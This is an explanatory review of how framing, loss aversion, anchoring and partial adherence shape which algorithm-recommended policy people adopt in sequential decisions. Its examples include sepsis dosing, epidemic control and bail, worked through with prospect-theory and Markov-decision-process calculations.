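# How human biases change which AI-recommended policy people adopt in sequential decisions

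## Choosing a policy from a set an algorithm recommends

Treating a patient through an illness, containing an epidemic and fighting a wildfire all require a series of linked decisions. Algorithms can work out good plans for such problems, but a person often makes the final decision, either by choosing one of several plans or by following only some of the advice. Experiments since the 1970s show that people's choices shift with the wording of the options and the number they see first, even when the substance is the same. These biases can also affect which of an algorithm's plans a person carries out, and therefore how good the outcome is.

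For example, an intensive care doctor might be treating a patient with sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ dysfunction. Every four hours, the doctor decides how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to give. A program trained on past patients shows three dose combinations and rates them as nearly equal for survival. The doctor picks one, then four hours later has to pick again for a patient whose condition now depends partly on the first choice.

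Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, built a program that produces lists of this kind from the hospital records of 20,940 patients. They tested it only on past records.

### The problem as a Markov decision process

The program treats sepsis care as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a sequential problem. The model needs the following:

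- States, the situations a patient can be in. Tang and colleagues took 48 variables from each four-hour stretch of a patient's record, grouped similar stretches into 750 states, and added two end states for death and discharge.
- Actions. There are 25 of them here, from five levels of fluid combined with five levels of vasopressor.
- Transitions, the probabilities that a patient in one state who receives a given action will be in each of the other states four hours later. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the patient got there.
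- Rewards. A patient who survives to discharge earns +100, a death in hospital earns −100, and everything in between earns 0.
- A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Tang and colleagues set it at 0.99 per step, so that a late death counts nearly as much as an early one.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its return is the total reward that following it brings on average, with later rewards discounted:

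return = average of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where r₁ is the reward after the first decision, r₂ the reward after the second, and γ the discount factor. The decisions that real doctors had made in the test records earned an average of 73.1. Leaving discounting aside, that corresponds to about 87 survivors in every 100 patients.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) restates a basic theorem that a problem with a single reward to maximise has at least one policy that is best from every state and needs no randomness or memory of earlier steps. So an algorithm could give the doctor just one policy.

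### Why an algorithm offers more than one option

Tang and colleagues argued against recommending only one action in medicine. Designers tend to reward survival because it is a clear goal and easy to measure, but that reward leaves out side effects, which can differ between doses that keep equally many patients alive, and some patients' preference for less invasive treatment. Tang and colleagues' program therefore lists every action that comes close enough to the best, and the doctor or patient chooses among them based on what the reward leaves out. A rule that assigns a set of actions to each state is called a set-valued policy. Fard and Pineau formalised the idea in 2011 with a method that required a full model of the problem and an exhaustive search, whereas the 2020 program by Tang and colleagues learned its lists from data.

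"Close enough" takes some care when decisions are linked. The obvious approach is to list every action whose return falls within, say, 5% of the best. But the usual calculation of an action's return assumes that every later decision will be the best one, and a doctor who picks freely from the list at each step will break that assumption. Tang and colleagues instead calculated Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and then the worst listed action at every later step. With V*(s) for the best possible return from state s, and ζ (zeta) for the margin, the program lists action a when

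Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s)

This matters for biased choosers because, if the values are right, a doctor who stays on the list can lose at most the share ζ of the best return, whatever habits guide the choice. At a 5% margin, a best return of 90 could fall to 85.5, or roughly two more deaths per hundred patients. But correct values are a large assumption. Tang and colleagues proved that their method works for problems in which no state recurs and no reward is negative, and sepsis care does not fit that description.

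With the margin at 5%, the program listed more than one action in half of the 750 states. Healthier patients had longer lists on average, presumably because a stable patient's outcome depends less on the exact dose. Tang and colleagues used two methods to estimate the return for someone who spreads their choices over the listed actions. The estimates were 84.3 and 89.7, compared with 91.6 and 92.2 respectively for the best single policy. The first is 8% below the best policy's return, which is more than the margin, though Tang and colleagues were wary of estimating returns from old records. Some lists oddly included both very high doses of the two treatments and no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that either choice led to similar results. Sparse data could also explain these lists, since an action was eligible for a state's list after as few as five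 appearances in the training records.

Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, applied sets to single decisions about the hormone dose in a cycle of in-vitro fertilisation and about whether to give an accident victim a massive transfusion. Tang and colleagues had assumed that the worst option in the set would be picked, but this study modelled how clinicians pick. A set's value depends on a "choice function", the probability that the clinician will pick each listed treatment for a given patient. Nobody knows the true choice function in advance, so the study used stand-ins, including one that picks at random from the set and one that picks in proportion to how often clinicians prescribed each treatment in the past. The random stand-in gives a floor for the set's real value if clinicians choose better than chance, which they would not do if their biases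 were strong enough.

An algorithm may also recommend several policies because goals conflict. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that should cut both travel times and pollution. The planners could weight each goal and combine the goals into one reward, but the weights may be hard to agree on. A faster train line might spoil a beautiful view, for example, and committee members might disagree about what the view is worth. Roijers and colleagues add that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. In their "decision support scenario", the algorithm discards only the policies that would not be best under any weights, and the users choose from the rest. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another, and these policies form the Pareto set.

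*Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (Wan, Zhang and Song, 2020) presents a tool built on this principle early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A city could choose among three levels of intervention, from few or no measures up to closed-off management. The tool weighed new infections against lost economic output, which was approximated from the drop in people's movement. For each of a range of weights between the two, the algorithm searched for the best policy, such as a rule that tightens measures once the number of infectious people passes a threshold. It then simulated each policy many times and plotted average infections and economic losses over time, with uncertainty bands. In a demonstration for Beijing, using data up to 10 February 2020, three of the resulting policies amounted to suppression, mitigation and something close to periodic lockdowns.

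Policymakers would compare the charts, pick a policy, take its first action, and repeat these steps with fresh data at the next decision point. Wan and colleagues showed in simulations of six Chinese cities that their policies generally did better than simple expert rules on the two costs. They thought data-driven methods arguably could not pick one policy from the Pareto set, and suggested putting the options to a committee or the citizens.

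### Four forms of recommendation

The epidemic tool and the sepsis program put different things before the person who decides, and other systems offer less than either. A recommendation can take four forms:

- Whole policies. The person compares complete rules, each with a forecast, and adopts one, as in the epidemic tool.
- A set of actions at each step. The sepsis program works this way. So does the system that Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested with 1,600 players of a wildfire game: at each step it faded out some of the burning tiles, and the player had to put out one of the others.
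- A rule of thumb. This is a short tip meant to hold across many states, which researchers can extract from a policy that an algorithm has learned. The person has to judge when it applies.
- A single recommendation, which the person accepts or overrides. The AI Clinician, an earlier sepsis model on which Tang and colleagues partly based theirs, selects one of 25 treatments for each of 750 patient states. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes an interface that puts this model's output in front of clinicians.

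The form of the recommendation affects where a bias can act. Someone who picks a whole policy chooses once, based on a description of the entire future, while someone who picks an action every four hours makes many small choices. The adopted policy is then what the person actually does over the whole sequence, and they may never have looked at it as a whole. They also could not have compared it with all the alternatives, because even two options in each of 375 states allow 2³⁷⁵ different policies, a number with 113 digits.

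Settings also differ in whether people can refuse a recommendation. Players of the wildfire game had to choose from the recommended set, whereas a doctor can ignore a suggested tip or dose. When people can refuse, it is useful to measure adherence, which is how often they do what the algorithm recommends, and their baseline policy, which is what they would have done without it.

Few experiments ask people to choose among whole policies. Most of the evidence concerns sets of actions, rules of thumb and single recommendations. Studies of linked decisions are also less common than one might expect. According to *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), most earlier work on bias in people working with AI covers either single-step decisions or one person working with one AI agent.

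### Framing, loss aversion and anchoring

The biases that recur in this literature come from experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People answered short questions, mostly on paper and mostly about one decision at a time, with no algorithm involved.

A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by describing the same options differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under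 the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Their explanation starts with the reference point, the outcome with which people compare the others. People who read how many will be "saved" tend to compare that number with 600 deaths and see each life as a gain, while people who read how many will "die" tend to compare it with no deaths and see each death as a loss. People tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and take risks when choosing between losses. The epidemic tool charts infections and economic damage, so it presents every policy as a forecast of losses. A chart of infections averted could show the same information, and the 1981 result is a reason to suspect that some policymakers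 would choose differently if they saw that chart instead.

Another problem in the same paper comes closer to choosing a policy. Players face a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with nothing. Those who reach the second stage can take $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, but they must choose before the game begins. Of 85 people, 74% chose the $30. Over both stages, the choice is between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. When 81 other people saw it in that form, only 42% chose the $30. The $30 looked certain in the staged version, although it depended on reaching the second stage. Sequential problems have many stages like this, so a designer who describes a policy has to decide whether to give the probabilities stage by stage or combine them.

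Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. It differs from the willingness to gamble when facing losses, though both depend on the reference point. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) gave the example of a $20 bet on a fair coin. People normally think of such a small bet as a chance to win or lose $20, whereas an economist might describe it as an even chance of ending up with $20 more or less in total wealth. Because the loss weighs more than the gain, many people decline the bet.

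The usual estimate is that losses weigh 2.25 times as much as equal gains, a figure from Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). Taken by itself, that factor means a person would want a chance of winning about $45 before risking $20. Later averages are mostly lower. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists two smaller reviews with even lower estimates, 1.31 for financial lotteries and between 1.49 and 1.73 for brand choices. Because these estimates vary, any prediction of how loss-averse people will treat a recommended policy is also uncertain.

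Anchoring is staying too close to a value or option seen first. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel land on 10 and 45 among those who saw it land on 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

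The same article connects anchoring to long plans. People preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) over drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red (50%). Tversky and Kahneman interpret this as people starting from the 90% and adjusting too little for the seven draws. This bias would make any plan in which many steps must all succeed look safer than it is.

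Framing and anchoring still affect people when an AI helps them choose. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023), in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices with an AI Teammate*, found effects of both among 400 people who searched for the best setting of two dials, partly with the help of a simple AI.

### Outcome loss, and when an override is a mistake

A changed choice need not be a worse one. Outcome loss is the return of the best policy in the recommended set minus the return of the adopted policy, judged by the decision maker's own stated goal. (How to calculate those returns is a problem in its own right.) One of the 1981 problems gives an unusually clean case. People faced two decisions together:

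- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions, one between a sure gain and a risky gain, and the other between a sure loss and a risky loss. Of these people, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, while 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss. When the two decisions are added together, the first pair leaves people exactly $10 worse off than the second, whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined totals to 86 other people, all of them chose the better pair.

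The two-stage game is harder to judge. Its $30 option is worth $7.50 on average and its $45 option $9, so choosing the more popular $30 option costs $1.50 if the goal is to maximize average winnings. A cautious player may prefer the better odds of winning something, in which case there is no loss. But caution cannot explain a preference that flips when somebody multiplies the probabilities of the two stages together.

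When the doctor overrides the sepsis program, bias is only one of at least three possible causes. The doctor may have private information, meaning relevant facts that never reached the algorithm. Straitouri and colleagues give the examples of a doctor's conversations with patients, a scout's impression of a young athlete, and an officer's handling of scarce resources in a disaster. The doctor may also have a different goal. The program's reward counts only survival, so accepting a slightly lower chance of survival to spare the patient a severe side effect will look like a mistake by that measure, even if it is the right choice given what the patient values. The third cause is bias, which explains the overrides that neither private information nor a different goal accounts for.

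An experimenter can separate these causes by holding the facts and the goals fixed and changing only the description, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their 600 patients. Records of real decisions seldom allow that. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) contains a simple model of the difficulty. In it, a person tries options but reads a real success as a success with probability u and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option that succeeds with probability μ will then seem to succeed with probability uμ + v(1 − μ). With u at 0.8 and v at 0, an option that works half the time seems to work 40% of the time. Someone who reads every outcome correctly, with an option that does work 40% of the time, would see the same success rate and make the same choices, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell which person is biased.

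## Models of a biased choice among recommended policies

A formal model lets us calculate when a bias changes someone's choice and how much worse the outcome is as a result. The simplest models cover a single choice, in which the person either compares two whole policies or decides whether to accept one recommendation.

### The prospect-theory formulas

Most models of framing and loss aversion start from prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed that people value gains and losses rather than final totals, and that they replace probabilities with "decision weights". Later work mostly uses the formulas that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. An outcome that differs from the reference point by x has the value

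v(x) = xᵃ if x is zero or positive

v(x) = −λ(−x)ᵃ if x is negative

where λ is the loss-aversion factor. The exponent a is below 1, so each further unit of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. A gain or loss with probability p gets the weight

w(p) = pᵍ / (pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ)^(1/g)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. Besides the λ of 2.25, they found that the median a was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median g was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With g at 0.61, a 5% chance of a gain counts as about 13%, and a 95% chance as about 79%.

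When an option has many possible outcomes, the formula for w applies to the probability of doing at least as well (or at least as badly) as each outcome. The 1979 version applied the weighting to each outcome's probability separately, so it could rank an option above one that was plainly better.

A policy in a sequential problem is an option with many possible outcomes, because chance affects every step. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) applies the theory to the total reward that a policy earns over all its steps. It shows that the best policy by this measure may have to choose some actions at random and keep track of the reward earned so far, which the best policy for average return does not need to do. An algorithm that lists only policies without these features may therefore leave out the one that a loss-averse person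 would like most.

### A choice between two policies

Suppose an algorithm recommends two policies. Policy A returns 40 for certain. Policy B returns 120 or −20 with equal probability, an average of 50. The decision maker's stated goal is the highest average return, so B is the better choice. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a be 1 and use the actual probabilities, so loss aversion is the only bias.

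Someone who compares the outcomes with 0 sees one loss, the −20:

A = 40

B = ½ × 120 − ½ × 2.25 × 20 = 37.5

This person adopts A, and the outcome loss is 10. Now suppose the screen shows how far each policy falls short of the best possible result, so that the person compares everything with 120:

A = −2.25 × 80 = −180

B = ½ × 0 − ½ × 2.25 × 140 = −157.5

This person adopts B, although only the description has changed. When every outcome is a loss, the factor of 2.25 multiplies all of them equally, so the policies rank by their average returns. The gloomier description therefore leads to the better choice here. Tversky and Kahneman's full formulas, with all their median values, give the same reversal by wider margins. A scores 25.7 to B's 14.2 under the earlier description, and −106 to B's −79 under this one.

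The predicted choice also depends on the loss-aversion factor. When gains and losses are measured from 0, A scores higher than B only if the factor is above 2. At 1.955, the average that Brown and colleagues found, B would narrowly win with a score of 40.45. Their 95% interval runs from just under 2 to just over 2, so the model cannot predict which of two policies this close a typical person would adopt.

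### When the recommendation becomes the reference point

The recommendation can also set the reference point. Suppose the algorithm recommends only A, and the person compares B with what A would have brought. Half the time B is 80 better, and half the time it is 60 worse, so B scores ½ × 80 − ½ × 2.25 × 60 = −27.5. A scores 0, so the person stays with A. If the algorithm recommends B instead, A is 80 worse half the time and 60 better the other half. A then scores −60, and the person stays with B. The same person therefore adopts whichever policy the algorithm recommends. This happens with any loss-aversion factor above 1.33, which is lower than most of the published averages.

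*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a general model of this effect for single recommendations. A person chooses between a safe and a risky action. The main example is a judge who can jail a defendant before trial (safe) or release them (risky). The outcome is bad if the defendant would commit a crime or fail to appear in court. The algorithm recommends one of the actions, and the judge may have private information, such as how the defendant answered questions in court.

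Let c₁ be the cost of playing safe when the outcome would have been good, and c₂ the cost of taking the risk when the outcome is bad. Let p be the judge's estimate of the probability of a bad outcome, after considering everything, including the recommendation. The risky action has an expected loss of p × c₂, and the safe action has an expected loss of (1 − p) × c₁. The judge should therefore take the risk when

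p ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a cost Δ, which the judge feels only after a mistake that went against the advice. If the algorithm recommended jail and the released defendant commits a crime, the judge feels a loss of c₂ + Δ. The judge now takes the risk only when

p ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

For example, if c₁ = 1, c₂ = 3 and Δ = 2, adding Δ lowers the threshold from 1/4 (0.25) to 1/6 (about 0.17). For a defendant whose risk is 0.2, release has an expected loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and jail has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so release is better. But a judge who has been advised to jail the defendant perceives the expected loss of release as 0.2 × 5 = 1, and so chooses jail. The actual expected loss is then 0.2 higher than it would have been with release.

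A recommendation to release can shift the threshold in the other direction. If it adds a penalty of 2 for needless caution, the threshold rises to 3/6, and the judge releases defendants whose risk is up to 0.5.

Loss aversion is one possible source of the extra loss Δ. McLaughlin and Spiess proved that a person who treats the recommended action as the reference point behaves as if Δ were (λ − 1) times the ordinary loss from the mistake. The example's Δ of 2 corresponds to a λ of 1.67. At a λ of 2.25, Δ would be 3.75 and the threshold about 0.13.

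Institutions can also penalize mistakes more heavily when people go against advice. A doctor who harms a patient after departing from accepted practice is more exposed to a malpractice suit, and a hiring manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the algorithm recommended the candidate. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, provides some field evidence of this kind of effect. The study compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes. The model differs slightly, because in it going against advice increases the penalty for mistakes, but both mechanisms move the judge's threshold in the same direction.

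In the model, increasing the extra penalty never reduces adherence or expected loss. The extra adherence is harmful because the judge's decisions then reflect less of their private information. A judge who is certain of the outcome is unaffected because they have no mistake to fear, but an unsure judge may follow the advice mainly to avoid the penalty. If the algorithm has much less information than the judge, its advice can be worse than no advice. Without the extra penalty, this could not happen to a judge who interprets the advice correctly.

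### Recommending less, or nothing

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that when one recommendation is harder to refuse, designers should have the algorithm give it less often. If judges are afraid to go against "jail", for example, the algorithm should recommend release in some borderline cases where it would otherwise recommend jail. Fewer judges then face a recommendation that distorts their decision. The proof requires some regularity conditions and applies only when the extra penalty for refusing is small.

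The benefit can be very small. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the person and the algorithm each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends the safe action when its own number is above a cut-off. If refusing has no extra cost, the best cut-off is 0.5. (An algorithm that made the decision alone, with error costs of 1 and 3, would play safe above 0.25, so the best advice differs from the best decision.) With an extra cost of 2, the best cut-off rises to about 0.51. The expected losses work out as follows:

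| Situation | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.3750 |
| With advice, no extra cost | 0.1875 |
| With advice, extra cost of 2 | 0.1910 |
| The same, with the best cut-off | 0.1909 |

Moving the cut-off undoes only about 2% of the damage from the extra penalty. That damage is small here anyway, and even a judge who feels the penalty is far better off with the advice than without it.

The algorithm can also give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. In the same example, adding "no recommendation" as a third message lowers the expected loss to 0.1265. Most of this improvement comes from three messages conveying more about the algorithm's number than two, so a person without the bias would gain almost as much.

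The effect of silence is easier to isolate when the algorithm normally shows an exact risk score, because hiding a score can only remove information. McLaughlin and Spiess give an example in which both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1 and the probability of a bad outcome is the average of the two random numbers. The algorithm's score then runs from 25% to 75%, and people read a score above 50% as advice to play safe. If taking a risk against that advice and being wrong adds a further loss of 1.25, the expected loss rises from 0.333 to 0.351.

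Now suppose the algorithm hides every score between 45% and 55%, which covers a fifth of all cases. People no longer feel pushed towards the safe action in those cases, a gain of 0.0074. The lost information offsets only 0.0003 of this gain, because a score near 50% is little help in choosing the better action. Hiding a band twice as wide would make that loss eight times as large. The example also assumes that the extra cost appears in full as soon as the score passes 50%. If it grew gradually with the score, hiding the middle scores would achieve less.

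In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested withholding advice in an online experiment. Each of 1,083 people made 25 separate hiring decisions about imaginary applicants, most of them with an algorithm that could recommend hiring or not hiring. The participants knew which job an applicant wanted, and the algorithm had data on the applicant's personality type. People made the right decision 69.5% of the time without advice, 76.2% of the time with advice based on the algorithm's best prediction, and 78.8% of the time when the algorithm gave no recommendation for two of the five personality types.

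The highest accuracy, 81.6%, came from an algorithm that always gave advice. Its designers had left out the engineering applicants, whom participants already knew to be good, and optimised the advice for the other jobs. Letting that algorithm sometimes withhold advice did not help. Accuracy was then 80.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment also did not penalise mistakes more heavily when they went against the advice. The results support designing advice around what people already know, but they provide little evidence about whether withholding advice relieves a fear of refusing it.

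### Anchoring as too much weight on the AI's answer

The judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's model estimates the risk correctly and still follows bad advice. Anchoring can distort the estimate itself. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, modelled this by changing Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Someone has to decide which of two answers is right, and has a prior belief, some evidence of their own and the output of an AI. In the model, the odds they give to the first answer are

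odds = (evidence ratio)^α × (AI ratio)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The evidence ratio is the probability of the person's evidence if the first answer is right, divided by its probability if the second answer is right. The AI ratio is the same comparison for the AI's output. A rational person has all three exponents at 1 and picks the first answer if the odds are above 1. In anchoring, β is above 1 and the person gives less weight to their own evidence and prior belief. In confirmation bias, the tendency to stick to what one already believed, γ (unrelated to the discount factor) is above 1.

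Suppose a doctor is choosing between two treatment plans and initially considers them equally likely to be the better one. The AI recommends plan A, which it does three times as often when A is better as when B is better. The doctor then examines the patient and finds signs that are four times as likely if B is better. The odds for plan A should be

¼ × 3 = 0.75

This is a 43% chance that A is better, so the doctor should choose B. With β at 1.5 and the other exponents still at 1, the odds become

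¼ × 3^1.5 = 1.30

The doctor now believes A has a 57% chance of being better and chooses it, although the true chance is still 43%. Any β above about 1.26 would reverse the choice, and a smaller β would be enough if the doctor also gave the examination too little weight.

Both models predict too much adherence, so a single decision cannot show which one applies. The judge in the earlier example, who feared blame, jailed a defendant whose risk was 0.2. A judge with no fear of blame would do the same if anchoring pushed the estimated risk above 0.25. Asking the judges for their estimates could distinguish the two cases, since only the anchored judge's should be too high. The choice of remedy depends on which model applies. Rastogi and colleagues tested whether more time to think reduces anchoring, but more time is unlikely to help a judge who already has the right estimate and fears the consequences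 of acting on it.

The anchoring model has two weaknesses when applied to real advice. It assumes that the person's evidence and the AI's output are independent once the right answer is fixed. But a doctor and a sepsis program may read the same chart. A doctor with a β of 1 would then count some of the evidence twice, so the right value is lower. The formula also doesn't account for whether people see the advice before or after forming a judgment. McLaughlin and Spiess cite two studies in which people followed an algorithm more closely when they saw its advice before making a provisional judgment. The model can only reproduce this with a different β for each order.

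### What the models assume

To predict a choice with prospect theory, an analyst must know the person's reference point. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1992 that no formal theory of framing was available, so their formulas apply only after a person has framed the options. In the two-policy example, a person with a loss-aversion factor of 2.25 adopts A for any reference point between −4 and 84, and B for any other. An analyst who mistakes "no change" for "the best forecast on the screen", or the reverse, will predict the wrong policy. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the recommended action is the reference point, but a patient might compare every plan with their health before the illness.

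The models also treat the strength of a bias as fixed. Lepel and Barakat assume that the value and weighting functions are already known, perhaps from surveys or earlier studies of similar people. But when the students in Tversky and Kahneman's study valued the same gambles again in a later session, their new answers had an average correlation of only 0.55 with their earlier ones. The penalty for refusing advice, Δ, can also change. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. A value of Δ measured during an election season would therefore be wrong for the rest of the year.

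Finally, the calculated losses depend on the objective being right. If the decision maker in the two-policy example must avoid ending up at −20, then A is the right choice, and the description that led to B caused the mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the designer and the judge agree on the costs of the two mistakes, and acknowledge that the extra cost of refusing may improve decisions if they disagree. Suppose a crime by a released defendant really costs 5, but the judge treats it as 3. The correct threshold is then 1/6, and an extra cost of 2 gives a judge who has been told to jail exactly that threshold. The reluctance to refuse then corrects the judge's error, and recommending jail less often could make the decisions worse.

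## Theory of how biased choices add up over many steps

The models so far cover a single choice. In a sequence, each choice also determines which situations the person will face later, including some they may handle badly. Models of sequential decisions show how losses can grow when people follow only part of the advice, judge each step separately, or give extra weight to immediate drawbacks.

### Following only part of the advice

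Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a person who receives a single recommended action at each step and can refuse it. The person follows the recommendation with probability θ (theta), the adherence level, and otherwise follows their baseline policy:

adopted policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy

One might expect the return of this mixture to lie somewhere between the returns of the two policies. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give an example with five states in which it can be lower than both:

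- State 1 is the start. It pays nothing and leads to state 2 or state 3.
- State 2 pays 0.1 and state 3 pays nothing. Each leads to state 4 or state 5.
- State 4 pays 1 at every step forever, and state 5 pays nothing forever.

With a discount factor of 0.5, each step of delay halves the value of a reward. The baseline policy goes from state 1 to state 3 and then to state 4, for a return of ¼ + ⅛ + … = 0.5. The recommended policy goes through state 2 instead and picks up the extra 0.1, which is discounted to 0.05, so its return is 0.55.

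Each policy also contains a bad choice that it never has to make. The person's habit in state 2 is to move to the worthless state 5, but without the algorithm they never reach state 2. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet compare it to a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing. The recommended policy, for its part, chooses state 5 from state 3, which does no harm to someone who follows all the advice and so never visits state 3. A person who follows only some of the advice can run into either mistake:

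| Route | What the person did | Return | Chance at 50% adherence | Chance at 90% adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 → 4 | Followed both times | 0.55 | 25% | 81% |
| 1 → 2 → 5 | Followed, then refused | 0.05 | 25% | 9% |
| 1 → 3 → 4 | Refused both times | 0.50 | 25% | 1% |
| 1 → 3 → 5 | Refused, then followed | 0 | 25% | 9% |
| **Average return** | | | **0.275** | **0.455** |

Someone who follows the advice half the time gets a return of 0.275, half that of the recommended policy. Even at 90% adherence, the person would have done better without the algorithm, and the advice helps only when adherence is above 95%.

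Switching between the two policies partway through causes the loss. A person who picked one of them with a single coin toss and followed it throughout would earn 0.525 on average.

The algorithm also causes some of the damage. A more careful one would recommend state 4 from state 3, even though it predicts that nobody will reach state 3. The return at 50% adherence would then be 0.4, and the advice would help when adherence is above 90%. The person would still choose badly in state 2, so the rest of the damage would remain.

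Grand-Clément and Pauphilet proved that for any adherence level between 0 and 1, and any amount, there is a problem in which advising the best policy leaves the person worse off than their baseline by at least that amount. The proof uses the same five states with a discount factor close to 1, so ending up in state 5 means losing a long stream of rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the baseline returns 98.0, and following the advice 90% of the time returns 80.5. The person does better than the baseline only if they follow the advice more than 99.95% of the time. But the proof concerns only the absolute size of the loss. In this example, all the returns grow together, and the person always keeps at least half of the baseline return.

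Mixing can also help. If state 5 gives a reward of 2 at every step instead of 0, the two bad choices become good ones, and a person who follows half the advice earns 0.775. This is more than either policy earns alone, but less than the 1.05 from the best possible policy (state 1 to state 2 to state 5). A mixture can beat both policies only if neither is the best possible. This could easily happen in practice, because an algorithm that lacks relevant facts may recommend a policy that isn't the best.

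These effects occur only when one decision affects later ones. If a doctor makes a single decision for each of several unrelated patients, ignoring good advice for one patient does not affect the others. In that case, the return falls in proportion to how often the doctor ignores the advice, and it stays between the returns of the two policies.

### Advice suited to the person's adherence

If the designer knows the baseline policy and the adherence level, the algorithm can take both into account. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's method, the value of a state is

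value = θ × (value of the best action to recommend) + (1 − θ) × (value of the baseline action)

where an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. This amounts to an ordinary Markov decision process in which every recommendation has only a θ chance of taking effect, so standard planning methods can solve it.

In the five-state example, with the discount factor back at 0.5, state 4 is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 and state 5 is worth 0. State 3 is worth 1, because the person goes on to state 4 whether or not they follow the (now sensible) advice. State 2 is worth 0.1 + θ, because the person goes on to state 4 only if they follow the advice there. The algorithm should therefore recommend state 2 only if 0.1 + θ is more than 1, so adherence (θ) must be above 90%. Below that, the best advice is to carry on as before.

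If the model is right, advice of this kind never leaves the person worse off than the baseline, because the algorithm can always recommend the baseline itself. The return also never falls as adherence rises. If the designer knows only a range for the adherence level and wants the best worst-case return, planning for the lowest value in the range is enough.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also tried the method on two less artificial problems, both with a discount factor of 0.99. In one, a person decides when to repair a machine that wears out. If their habit is never to repair it, advising them to follow the ordinary best policy can reduce the return by up to 13.3% compared with suitable advice. With the more sensible habit of repairing the machine once it breaks, the reduction is at most 4.0%.

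The other problem is a simplified medical one, in which a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose for a patient in one of five states of health. The ordinary best policy gives a low dose in the two healthiest states and a high dose in the other three. Recommending this policy loses up to 6.5% if the doctor always gives a low dose when ignoring the advice, up to 1.0% if the doctor gives a medium dose, and almost nothing if the doctor gives a high dose, presumably because a low dose undertreats very sick patients. In both problems the loss depends heavily on what people do when they ignore the advice, so adherence alone is a poor guide to the loss.

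The model's main limit is that it ignores why people deviate. In the model, someone who refuses advice goes back to the same baseline action whether the reason is habit, fear of a loss or private information. If people override mostly when they have information the algorithm lacks, the model will underestimate their return. Biases also do not affect choices at random. The judge in the previous section who feared blame was reluctant to refuse one particular recommendation, and only in uncertain cases.

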